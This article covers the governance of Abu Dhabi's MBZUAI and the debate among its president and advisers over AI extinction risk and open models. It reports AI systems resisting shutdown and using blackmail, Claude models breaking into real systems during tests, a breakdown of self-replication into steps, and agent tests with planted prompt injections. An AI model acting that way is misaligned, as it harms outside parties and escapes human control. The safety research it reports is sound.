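# Foreign presidents, trustees and advisers of MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university

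## The university, its governing posts and who has held them

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a public university in Masdar City, a planned district of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The government of Abu Dhabi founded it in 2019 as a graduate school for AI research. The federal education ministry licensed it in April 2020, and it began teaching online in January 2021 with 78 students and 11 faculty members. It added a bachelor's degree in 2025. By August 2026 it had more than 900 students and 140 faculty, according to a press notice on China.com, *阿布扎比人工智能大学开启新学年，计算生物、人机交互专业迎来首批学生* (2026). Its Institute of Foundation Models builds large AI models. Both of the university's presidents and several of its first trustees came from universities abroad. Some of them have spoken publicly about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction and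 how freely developers should share their models.

### The posts and their powers

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then Ruler of Abu Dhabi, created the university by Law No. 25 of 8 September 2019. The full English text is in *The Official Gazette* (2019) of the Abu Dhabi Government. Article 2 makes the university a legal person with full capacity to act and affiliates it to the Executive Council, the emirate's government. The Council's chairman in 2019 was Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then Crown Prince, after whom the university is named. He has since become Ruler of Abu Dhabi and President of the UAE, and his son Sheikh Khaled has taken over as chairman of the Council (Aletihad, 2024).

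The Board of Trustees is the university's governing body. It has at least five members, including a chairman and a vice-chairman. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints them all for renewable three-year terms. Article 6 lists nineteen powers, the last of which covers anything else the Executive Council assigns. The board approves the university's general policy and strategic plans, which must be "in accordance with the policy of the Emirate and State". It also approves the draft budget, the scientific research policies, and the agreements and research partnerships the university makes inside or outside the emirate. It awards degrees and can set up companies and endowment funds.

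Some of these decisions also need the Executive Council's approval. The president drafts the annual budget, the trustees approve it, and the Council has the final say. The Council must also consent to internal financial and staff regulations, student fees and stipends, and any new branch campus. The trustees can set research policy and approve partnerships without the Council's consent, as long as the partnerships fit the budget and the law. On paper, therefore, the trustees decide how openly the university publishes its work and with whom it collaborates.

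The president is the university's chief executive. The English text of the law calls the president "Chairman of the University", but the chairman of the Board of Trustees is a different person. The board recommends a candidate, and the chairman of the Executive Council appoints the president. The president runs the university from day to day, drafts its programmes and budget, hires and dismisses staff, represents it in court, and reports to the trustees on its performance. The law sets no term for the president and no procedure for removal. Eric Xing, the current president, has claimed that the university has full autonomy. Under the law, the emirate's government chooses the president and trustees and approves the budget, and an annual government appropriation is listed first among the university's sources of income.

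MBZUAI also has a separate Advisory Board, which the law does not provide for. According to an older leadership page, MBZUAI's *Leadership and governance*, the board meets once a year, compared with four times for the trustees, and its members make recommendations on the university's specialties and act as its ambassadors. It cannot approve or block anything. A launch press release of October 2019, carried by Zawya, lists Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, as chairman. The other members were two more ministers, Sarah Al Amiri and Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi; the head of Abu Dhabi's finance department, Jassem Al Zaabi; and one person from outside the Emirati government, Min Wanli, then a chief scientist at the Chinese company Alibaba. The older leadership page lists the same four Emiratis but not Min.

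### The first board and the two presidents

Sheikh Mohamed appointed the first seven trustees on 2 October 2019. His Resolution No. 41, printed in the October edition of the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2019), lists only their names and the three-year term. The launch press release is the source for the posts they held at the time.

- Sultan Ahmed Al Jaber, the chairman, was a UAE minister of state who led the founding of the university; he later became minister of industry and president of the COP28 climate conference.
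- Peng Xiao was, and in October 2026 still was, chief executive of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, reported.
- Sir Michael Brady was a professor of oncological imaging at the University of Oxford.
- Daniela Rus directed, and still directs, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).
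- Anil Jain was a professor of computer science at Michigan State University.
- Andrew Yao was dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences at Tsinghua University in Beijing.
- Kai-Fu Lee was a technology executive and venture capitalist in Beijing, where he runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures; he later founded the AI company 01.AI.

Brady was also the university's interim president, so he ran it while sitting on the board that supervised him. He held the presidency through the year in which MBZUAI obtained its licence and recruited its first students. In late 2020 the university announced his successor, Eric Xing, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Xing took office in January 2021, as classes began, and still holds the post. He was not a trustee for his first four years as president.

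The first board's term ended in October 2022, and it is unclear how the government renewed it. The September edition of *The Official Gazette* (2022) has Executive Council resolutions on the trustees of the Emirates College for Advanced Education, Khalifa University and Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi, and the November edition of *The Official Gazette* (2022) has one on Rabdan Academy. Neither edition has a resolution on MBZUAI, and the contents list of the October edition of *The Official Gazette* (2022) doesn't include one. A renewal may have come at another date or gone unpublished. The 2019 law has no rule for trustees whose term ends without a renewal.

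The older leadership page, which dates from the last period of Al Jaber's chairmanship, still lists six of the seven original trustees. Yao had left, and the seventh member was Mansoor Al Mansoori, chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Health and a member of the Executive Council. He had earlier been G42's chief operating officer, according to his university biography, MBZUAI's *His Excellency Mansoor Al Mansoori*. The board thus lost an academic from abroad and gained a second member with a G42 background, well before the larger change of 2025.

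### The board since February 2025

On 2 February 2025 the university announced a new board of nine under Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak, who replaced Al Jaber as chairman (MBZUAI, *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees*, 2025). Brady, Jain, Lee and Al Mansoori left, and only Rus and Peng Xiao kept their seats.

Al Mubarak is one of the most powerful officials in the emirate. He is chief executive of Mubadala, a sovereign investment firm with $385 billion in assets, and chairs the Executive Affairs Authority, which advises the UAE's president on policy. His biography, MBZUAI's *H.E. Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*, also lists him as a member of the Executive Council since 2004, a G42 board member since Mubadala invested in that company in 2020, and vice-chair of MGX, an AI investment fund that G42 and Mubadala set up in March 2024. He is also a trustee of New York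 University and helped establish its Abu Dhabi campus.

Three other Emirati officials joined the board with him. Jassem Al Zaabi, the finance chief, moved up from the Advisory Board. Saif Saeed Ghobash is secretary general of the Executive Council and had signed its 2022 resolutions on the other universities' boards. Rima Al Mokarrab Al Muhairi directs strategic affairs at the Executive Affairs Authority, which Al Mubarak chairs. The other new members were Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chip designer AMD; Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel and a partner at the law firm Paul Hastings; and Xing, who reports to the board.

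| Trustee | October 2019 | Before February 2025 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sultan Al Jaber | Chair | Chair | – |
| Peng Xiao | Member | Member | Member |
| Daniela Rus | Member | Member | Member |
| Michael Brady | Member | Member | – |
| Anil Jain | Member | Member | – |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Member | Member | – |
| Andrew Yao | Member | – | – |
| Mansoor Al Mansoori | – | Member | – |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | – | – | Chair |
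| Jassem Al Zaabi | – | – | Member |
| Saif Ghobash | – | – | Member |
| Rima Al Muhairi | – | – | Member |
| Lisa Su | – | – | Member |
| Martin Edelman | – | – | Member |
| Eric Xing | – | – | Member |

In 2019 four of the seven trustees worked at universities outside the UAE: Brady, Rus, Jain and Yao. The figure is three without Brady, who was also running MBZUAI. After Yao left, three of seven remained, though Brady was by then an emeritus professor at Oxford with an adjunct post at MBZUAI. Since February 2025 Rus has been the only one of nine, apart from Xing, who holds a chair at Carnegie Mellon but sits on the board as MBZUAI's president. Xing answers to the board for the research policies he brings to it, so Rus is the only working academic on the board who is not accountable to it for those policies.

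Links to G42 grew over the same period. In 2019, Peng Xiao was the only trustee with a post there. Now Peng Xiao, Edelman and Al Mubarak all have one. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development* reported that the new trustees included four of the five board members of the fund MGX, and said the change arguably brought the university closer to the emirate's top executives and investors. These overlapping posts do not show whether any decision about research has changed.

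Xing (2025) welcomed the new trustees the next day in a message to staff and students. He called their range of experience crucial for "the accelerated growth of our university" and tied it to a plan to expand into public health, life science, energy and other fields that the UAE considers important for its development. Under the 2019 law, such a plan needs the board's approval.

### Who had the authority to appoint it

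Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan issued the 2025 resolution. But the 2019 law reserves the appointment of trustees for the chairman of the Executive Council, a post then held by Sheikh Khaled. Sheikh Tahnoon is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of both G42 and MGX. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), which the Ruler created by law in January 2024. The Abu Dhabi Media Office described its task as developing and carrying out policies on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology. Three of the council's six founding members, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao, now sit on the MBZUAI board.

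The university cited no law in its announcement, saying only that Sheikh Tahnoon had acted "under the directives" of the Ruler. No published amendment to Law No. 25 has surfaced that would explain the switch. The law establishing the AIATC, or a later one, may have moved the university from the Executive Council to the new body. This would probably have needed new legislation, since MBZUAI's law has no clause allowing the Executive Council to transfer the university to another parent body. The Ruler included such a clause when he set up the Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority in October 2019. The switch may instead have been a simple delegation. The Ruler makes the emirate's laws, and his instruction may have been enough in practice.

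Two later facts suggest that power over universities has not generally shifted to the AIATC. In March 2026 Sheikh Khaled, acting as chairman of the Executive Council, named the trustees of a sister institution, according to Mohamed Bin Zayed University for Humanities' *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed issues resolution reconstituting Board of Trustees* (2026). According to MBZUAI's current leadership page, *Leading with purpose*, the chairman of the Executive Council still appoints the president. If the 2025 arrangement rests on a change in the law, that change may apply only to MBZUAI's trustees, and not to its president or to other universities. There is no sign that the two councils disagree over the arrangement. Sheikh Khaled is vice-chairman of the AIATC, and the Executive Council's secretary general received a seat on MBZUAI's new board.

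The same people have held the top posts since. The current leadership page lists Al Mubarak as chairman and Xing as president. Sheikh Tahnoon remained head of the AIATC when the Ruler reappointed its members in October 2025, according to The Tribune's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence & Advanced Technology Council* (2025). No later resolution on MBZUAI's trustees has appeared. If the three-year term in the 2019 law still applies, the trustees' term runs until February 2028.

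### Michael I. Jordan's position

Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the best-known foreigners associated with MBZUAI, but he is not on the 2019 or 2025 list of trustees. In January 2022 the university made him a laureate professor and honorary director of its new Laureate Faculty Program. According to MBZUAI (2022), the programme honours eminent AI researchers who take up faculty positions there, and Jordan was to help Xing develop it. His role is advisory and carries no vote on the budget, research policy or partnerships. He has kept his Berkeley chair, which his MBZUAI faculty profile, *Michael Jordan*, lists alongside the laureate title.

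## Eric Xing on extinction risk, regulation and open models

Six months into his presidency, Xing warned that companies were racing to build "monster models" before they understood the smaller ones, in an interview with Wired Middle East, *The head of Abu Dhabi's AI university wants to defuse a tech 'atomic bomb'* (2021). The large models included OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and a Google model with 1.6 trillion. He said AI researchers often don't know what a larger model will do, whereas physicists know how powerful a bomb is. Engineers can usually trace a plane crash to a faulty part, but AI researchers, he said, found that sort of debugging too tedious and unrewarding. He feared that an opaque model advising a power plant could cause an industrial accident. He wanted a general theory of machine learning, comparable to the Standard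 Model in physics, that would make such systems easier to understand.

Xing considered an attack on people by machines, as in the *Terminator* films, technically impossible for at least a few hundred years. He also doubted that anyone needed a model with 100 billion parameters, though the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) has since built one with 375 billion.

### The 2023 essay: growth curves and AGI

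By 2023 the public debate had turned to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. In *The RenAIssance*, Xing (2023) dismissed the idea as closer to science fiction than science. The World Economic Forum published the essay on 12 November, ten days after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

Xing argued that forecasts of dangerous AI extrapolate from a few years of rapid growth, and that physical laws, energy supply and the limits of a given method end all such growth, as they did for transistor density on chips. He is right that growth ends, but this does not show at what level. Transistor density rose for about half a century before it slowed, and AI could likewise pass human ability before its progress levels off.

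Xing told The Deep View, a podcast, that he would not be surprised if a language model soon won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The newest model at the time was OpenAI's "Strawberry", released in September 2024. He attributed such success to memory, saying that a model that has memorized enough sequences of words can reach an answer by prediction. Goldman (2025), in *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase of AI power*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores in July 2025.

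That explanation does not fit a result from December 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old question is whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Anthropic model showed that the answer is no by finding a counterexample, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). Nobody had known of a counterexample, so the model could not have memorised it.

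Xing's second premise is that there is no evidence that today's software, hardware and mathematics will lead, without "major paradigm disruptions", to AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. One discovery in mathematics does not refute this, because AGI would need many other abilities. The IFM's own work gives mixed evidence. Xing told The Deep View that language models could not yet plan a trip well, because that takes several steps of reasoning. The IFM's K2 Horizon models of September 2026 keep the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and add reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for the outcome. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that the largest model scored 65.3% on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of work with software tools. The same model scored only 8.6% on a set of frontier physics problems, according to its model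 card (IFM, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*). Xing's essay does not define a new paradigm, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning counts as one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Xing's doctoral advisers, had already answered this kind of argument. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he agreed that human-level AI needs further breakthroughs but denied that anyone can predict when they will come. He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. If Russell is right, AGI could arrive soon even if it requires a new paradigm.

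### The bicycle and the steps to extinction

In the essay's best-known argument, Xing compared people who fear extinction to someone who sees a bicycle go ever faster, with training, lighter materials and a motor, and concludes that it will eventually fly. In his view, they assume that a chatbot with encyclopaedic knowledge will become an AGI, and then a superintelligence with emotional intelligence, consciousness and the ability to reproduce, which will turn against humans and have the means to kill them all. Each jump would need a scientific breakthrough, and he considered these breakthroughs "likely impossible". If every jump is necessary and improbable, the whole sequence is very improbable.

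Russell replies that several of these jumps are unnecessary. He argues that a machine becomes dangerous by competently pursuing the wrong objective, and that it needs no consciousness or hatred to do so. A capable system with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

Xing has described a similar danger. He told The Deep View that the "real risk" from an out-of-control system was that it might keep training itself on some endless objective and use enough energy to cause an environmental disaster. His example, too, involves no malice or consciousness. He wanted such systems to have an off switch, and the remaining disagreement is about whether people could still use it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, said on a panel with Xing at Davos in January 2026 that experiments had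 already found AI systems that tried to avoid shutdown and were willing to use blackmail, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026).

Self-reproduction may not need a separate breakthrough. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) breaks it down into ordinary computing tasks: finding the agent's files, retrieving its weights, copying them to another machine and running them there. The paper uses a model's success rates on these tasks to estimate its ability to replicate.

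Other researchers describe how AI could lead to catastrophe without a sudden revolt. Competition could push companies and governments to replace people with AI in production, management and the military, until people lose control of all three. An opinion article in Time argued that human marginalisation or extinction could follow if the systems' goals conflicted with ours. In an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a researcher who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* said that human disempowerment and extinction, whether fast or gradual, may be "more likely than not".

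The bicycle analogy is therefore weak against Russell's argument and the gradual route, neither of which relies on machines becoming conscious or hostile. It is stronger against confident predictions, because both arguments assume that AI will become capable enough to defeat attempts to correct it, or that people will stop trying. The evidence so far doesn't establish either assumption.

### Human checkpoints

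Xing also argued that AI is mostly digital, so people have many chances to check what it does before it affects the physical world. He contrasted it with virology, where a broken flask can release a pathogen. At Davos he pointed out that the idea behind a nuclear bomb is public, yet few people can get the materials and laboratories to build one. He said AI software must leave the computer to do physical harm, and called this "already one extra checkpoint".

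Bengio answered that people can act for the AI, and that robots eventually will. Xing replied that those people face checkpoints too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, also on the panel, objected that AI can do great harm without leaving the computer. He said that finance consists almost entirely of information, and that simple recommendation algorithms had already done serious damage through social media.

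A digital checkpoint failed in 2026, when Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such cases. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

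These cases partly support Xing. In the essay he blamed the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters on human management, and here too people made the first mistake. But he had presented the digital setting as a source of extra safety, and the models crossed from a test into other organisations' systems over an ordinary internet connection, without a laboratory, a robot or a human accomplice. Checkpoints can reduce the risk only if people set them up correctly and the AI system does not get around them.

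### Regulation and Big Tech

In the essay, Xing also claimed that the regulation then under discussion was not meant to prevent extinction but was "designed to undermine the open-source AI community", which threatened Big Tech's profits. He argued that costly rules would favour a few large firms over start-ups and universities.

The claim about costs is plausible, because a large company can pay for licences and audits more easily than a university can. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, also worried about concentrated power and argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. But Xing offered no evidence that regulators intended to help Big Tech, and his explanation doesn't fit academics such as Russell and Bengio. At Davos, Bengio said he worried about concentrated power and proposed international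 treaties so that no single company or government would control dangerous systems.

Whether the risk is real also doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A company could exaggerate a real danger to hurt its competitors, and a sincere regulator could act on a mistaken fear. Xing has his own interest, since he founded an institute that releases open models, but that doesn't make his arguments wrong either.

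Xing has since told The Deep View that governments should regulate the use and distribution of AI and leave the science largely alone. He compared this approach to drug regulation. He also compared a model to a gun, saying that the user is responsible for the harm. He said strict laws written early might fit the technology badly and cause countries to miss opportunities. He was optimistic about an eventual international agreement, though he noted that Europe took about a century to adjust to the printing press.

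### Xing's position since 2023

In the July 2025 interview with Goldman for *Fortune*, Xing discussed open source and world models, systems that simulate how an environment changes. He was sceptical of the hype about world models, saying developers were making "pretty video generators" when a true world model should help AI reason about cause and effect. The IFM released its own world model, PAN, that November.

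At Davos he divided intelligence into levels. Current language models have "textual" intelligence, or book knowledge. Physical intelligence would let a system act in an unfamiliar environment, such as a snowy mountain path. Social intelligence would let systems understand their own limits and divide up work, and philosophical intelligence would include curiosity and some sense of identity. He said AI was "very far" from philosophical intelligence. He also said nobody had yet seen two language models collaborate. The IFM's training data for K2 Horizon, published ten months later, include material on delegating work to subagents, so social intelligence may be closer than he suggested.

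MBZUAI's *Beyond language* (2026), published in April, summarises an interview Xing gave to *The Washington Post*. He repeated that language models cannot learn everything from text, just as nobody learns to swim from a book. He also described using world models to simulate living cells and test drugs. The summary does not mention extinction or safety.

Xing still thinks, as he did in 2023, that current methods fall well short of AGI, though he now has a more detailed account of what they lack and is building alternatives. His tone on safety has softened. In 2023 he called existential risks "ludicrous". At Davos he asked Bengio how to measure risk, admitted he did not know the exact answer, and agreed that society needs both technical and social guardrails. He also criticised systems that finish all their training before anyone tests them against the real world, partly because this leaves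 too few points at which to spot a risk. But he still could not see how a system as limited as today's could "become super intelligent and come back and go after us".

### Open weights and fully open models

Xing's main argument for openness, which follows from his worry in 2021, is that outsiders cannot find the faults in a model they cannot examine. He told The Deep View that secrecy does not produce security, because secrets eventually leak and fewer people know how to contain a problem. He also argued that open models let universities and start-ups compete. In *Fortune* he added a political reason, calling MBZUAI an "ambassador center" for American research norms such as open source and scientific transparency. He has also cited openness in response to critics of the university's security.

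Developers use "open" for different kinds of release. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or customise the model, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and method, so researchers can look for the source of a fault in the data or retrain the model to test an explanation.

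MBZUAI has moved from the first kind of release towards the second. In 2023 it launched Jais, a downloadable Arabic and English model built with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras, according to MBZUAI's *In a wide-ranging discussion with Abu Dhabi's Department of Community Development* (2023). A separate project, LLM360, began publishing training code and checkpoints, copies of a model saved at stages of its training. The university set up the IFM in May 2025, and the institute now has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris.

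In September 2025, MBZUAI (2025) and G42 described K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, as a "leading open-source system". Four months later, MBZUAI (2026) and its partners said its successor, K2 Think V2, was the first version to be open "from end-to-end", implying that the original was not. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside register, links to public data, weights and training code for V2.

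K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, followed on 3 September 2026. MBZUAI (2026) called it the largest fully open release in history and said that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But according to IFM's card for the largest model, only the final checkpoint was out, and the data, training code and earlier checkpoints would follow. IFM's card for a smaller model, *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, listed all of these as public.

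By November the IFM had largely closed the gap. The K2 Team listed 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories across the six models. For the later stages of training it published the software that generates the data, and a regenerated dataset may differ from the original. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the whole training process, since the largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in its first stage alone. Outsiders can still study the checkpoints and data, or experiment with the smaller models.

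### Safety tests of the K2 models

The IFM has published safety tests with its K2 models. *K2-Think* (2025) calls safe operation "essential" for open release. The model was nearly perfect at maintaining its refusals across a conversation, but weaker at recognising cyber and physical risks.

The K2 Horizon tests are much broader. The K2 Team gave each model 88 sets of chat tasks, with 16,458 scored answers per model. The largest model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests, and the smallest scored 0.873. In two sets, the largest also refused about half of the harmless requests, which were designed to look suspicious. It resisted jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) slightly less well than its predecessor, which the IFM described in *K2-V2* (2025), but refused far fewer harmless requests. In a regional test, it refused 99.5% of adversarial requests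 about UAE institutions, including government bodies and the royal family.

It did worse as an agent working with files, code and a web browser. The team ran 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones in isolated environments and compared the largest model with three Chinese models.

| Result (%) | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no usable help, direct malicious requests | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
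| Gave no usable help, hidden malicious instructions | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Gave no usable help, all malicious tasks | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Completed harmless tasks | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

The hidden instructions were in web pages, files or tool outputs that the agent came across during a legitimate task. K2 Horizon gave usable help towards the harmful goal in 62.5% of the 40 such tasks, though with so few tasks, small differences between models mean little. The team concluded that the model recognises alarming words better than dangerous actions. It advised users to keep a person in charge of important steps, and said the results did not support using any of the six models as unattended agents.

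The tests have two large gaps. The team did not examine deception, persuasion, or whether the models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the chat tests assumed an attacker using an ordinary chat interface. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so even a model with a high refusal score offers little protection against a determined attacker. The results came out about two months after the weights, so early users did not have them. The launch card for the largest model had performance scores but no safety results.

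### The problem of recall

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change it or shut it down for everyone. The IFM can publish a corrected version of K2 Horizon, but it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Bengio's objection at Davos builds on this difference. He considered today's open models beneficial on balance, including for safety, but said developers should stop open release before AI can generate the genetic sequence of a virus that could kill half the planet. He argued that nobody should publish such a sequence, and that a model able to generate them would be more dangerous than any one of them.

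Xing replies that closing a model does not stop misuse. He accepted in The Deep View that a "bad player" might turn an open model into a malicious tool, but expected such people to find the technology elsewhere. He also argues that openness gives many more researchers the means to understand and contain the danger. At Davos he added that a would-be attacker still needs materials and a laboratory.

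His reply is strong when similar models are already public, because withholding one more achieves little. It is weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, which could give attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. They would still face physical checkpoints, but a capable model could help them get past some, for instance by solving technical problems that would otherwise need an expert. Deciding whether a model has reached Bengio's threshold requires testing whether it can help with weapons, and the IFM's published evaluation of K2 Horizon did not include such tests.

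## What the trustees and other advisers have said about AI safety

Like Xing, Michael I. Jordan, MBZUAI's best-known honorary professor, dismisses talk of human extinction from AI, but for different reasons. Andrew Yao, one of the first trustees, has co-written some of the best-known warnings about that risk. Other trustees have concentrated on job losses, weapons, opaque software or errors in face recognition.

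### Michael I. Jordan: a market instead of a mind

Jordan was one of Xing's doctoral advisers, according to Wired Middle East's *Abu Dhabi university recruits the 'Michael Jordan of AI'* (2022). He set out his main objection to the field in the essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* in 2018, four years before he took his MBZUAI title. The essay opens with a scan during his wife's pregnancy, when a geneticist saw white spots around the heart of the fetus, a marker for Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. Jordan found that this figure was based on a British study from about a decade earlier that had used a lower-resolution machine. The newer machine was probably showing noise as spots. The couple declined a follow-up test that had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus, and their daughter was born healthy. Jordan thought that many other parents had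 received the same false alarm and that some had lost healthy babies to the test.

The hospital had used data from another place and time without checking that they still applied, and no thinking machine was involved. Jordan argued that engineers lacked a discipline for building such systems safely, and that imitating the human mind would not give them one. Instead, he preferred the goals of "intelligence augmentation", meaning tools such as search engines that extend what people can do, and "intelligent infrastructure", meaning the networks of data, computers and devices behind medicine, transport and finance.

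He also co-wrote *How AI Fails Us* with Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues. The paper calls the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people "both unproductive and dangerous" and argues that this pursuit tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite.

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) turned these objections into a research programme. He held the MBZUAI title by then, though he listed only Berkeley and the French institute Inria as his affiliations. He argued that a large language model resembles a culture as much as a person, because it condenses the writing of a vast number of people. He expects future AI to work like a market, in which people and machines trade, compete and keep information to themselves. More data will not solve the problem of withheld information, since a seller who knows that a product is bad still has a reason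 to hide it.

Economists deal with hidden information by designing contracts. In Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), Jordan gave the example of a drug regulator. A company may submit a drug it knows is useless, because such drugs sometimes pass trials by chance and approval could be very profitable. The regulator can offer a menu of contracts under which the company pays some of the testing costs and its reward depends on the results.

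Jordan and three colleagues proved that such a menu removes the incentive to gamble if and only if its options can be expressed as e-values. An e-value is a number *E*, calculated from the trial data, whose average is at most 1 when the drug does not work:

E[*E* | the drug does not work] ≤ 1

If a company stakes $1 million on a useless drug and receives *E* times its stake, it gets back at most $1 million on average.

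The regulator doesn't need to know what happens inside the company, and Jordan takes the same approach to AI. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that building systems nobody understands is acceptable if engineers put suitable checks around them. A bank that refuses someone a loan, for example, could show the applicant about 50 similar people, some of whom got the loan, so that the applicant can see what to change. It need not explain the circuits of its model. Xing, by contrast, wanted a general theory that would make large models understandable.

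Another of Jordan's checks deals with confident errors. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures and is accurate overall. But when Jordan's team used its 200 million predicted structures to test a link between two properties of proteins, the result had a very narrow margin of error that did not include the true value, probably because AlphaFold was trained on few proteins of the relevant kind. The team's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of laboratory measurements to correct the result and its margin of error.

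Jordan also wants people to be able to earn money from their data. He sits on the board of United Masters, a music company that pays artists when brands use their songs. His aim is hard to reconcile with fully open models such as MBZUAI's K2 series, because publishing the training data makes it free to everyone, including any work whose creators would have wanted payment.

### Jordan's answer on extinction

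In the same interview, from May 2026, Jordan called the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell "science fiction". He said such talk demoralises people in their twenties, who hear that AI will either wipe out humanity or leave them nothing to do. He worried more about relations between labour and capital. According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he had attacked the plan to take humanity's knowledge for free to build an AGI at a Paris conference in February 2025. Xing told the same conference that AI was "only a piece of software".

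The main objection to Xing's bicycle argument is Russell's point that a dangerous AI system need not resemble a human mind. Russell has warned that the race between companies could end in human extinction, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. Yoshua Bengio told a meeting at the United Nations in September 2026 that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). He added that such a system might not need to get past any technical security, because it could persuade a person to help it.

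Jordan's economic proposals don't clearly meet this objection. A contract restrains a drug company because the company wants money and a regulator can enforce the terms. But the designers of an AI system may not know what goal it has learned, and a capable enough system might deceive the regulator.

Jordan replied that researchers already work with recursive and self-improving algorithms and he does not see them getting out of control like a virus. When the interviewer raised the risks of software that acts without supervision, he pointed to aviation, where autopilots do most of the flying, pilots step in when needed, and crashes have become rarer. The example supports his case for combining people with automation, but an autopilot has a narrow task and cannot make plans to get around the pilot.

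He also said the extinction scenario was not worth thinking about, "whether it's even true or not", which leaves open how large the danger is. But Jordan doesn't regard current practice as safe. He compared AI developers to chemical engineers who throw ingredients together and cause explosions, and his 2025 paper says of the field's lack of basic theory, "We are winging it."

### Daniela Rus

Rus has been a trustee since 2019, and her main work on safety during that time concerns small networks that people can inspect. In *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (2020), Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani, Rus and colleagues trained a controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections to keep a car in its lane. The controller was small enough for the researchers to examine what individual neurons did as the car steered. A conventional image-processing network first reduced the camera picture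 to 32 features, so the steering decisions were easier to inspect than the image processing.

In a 2023 study in *Science Robotics*, Rus and colleagues used related "liquid" networks, which adjust how they respond to new inputs over time, to fly drones. They trained the networks to fly towards a target in a forest in summer, then tested them in other seasons and surroundings, where they performed better than standard networks. This matters for safety because a network that has learned to rely on an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the leaves, can fail when that detail changes. But the experiments covered only narrow navigation tasks and did not test whether a general-purpose system would deceive people or resist control.

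Rus's book *The Mind's Mirror* (2024), written with Gregory Mone, presents AI as a tool that extends human abilities and has risks that people can manage. She co-founded Liquid AI, which has released open-weight models small enough to run on phones and laptops. No clear statement from her has been found on the risk of human extinction from AI, or on when a developer should withhold a model's weights.

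### Andrew Yao

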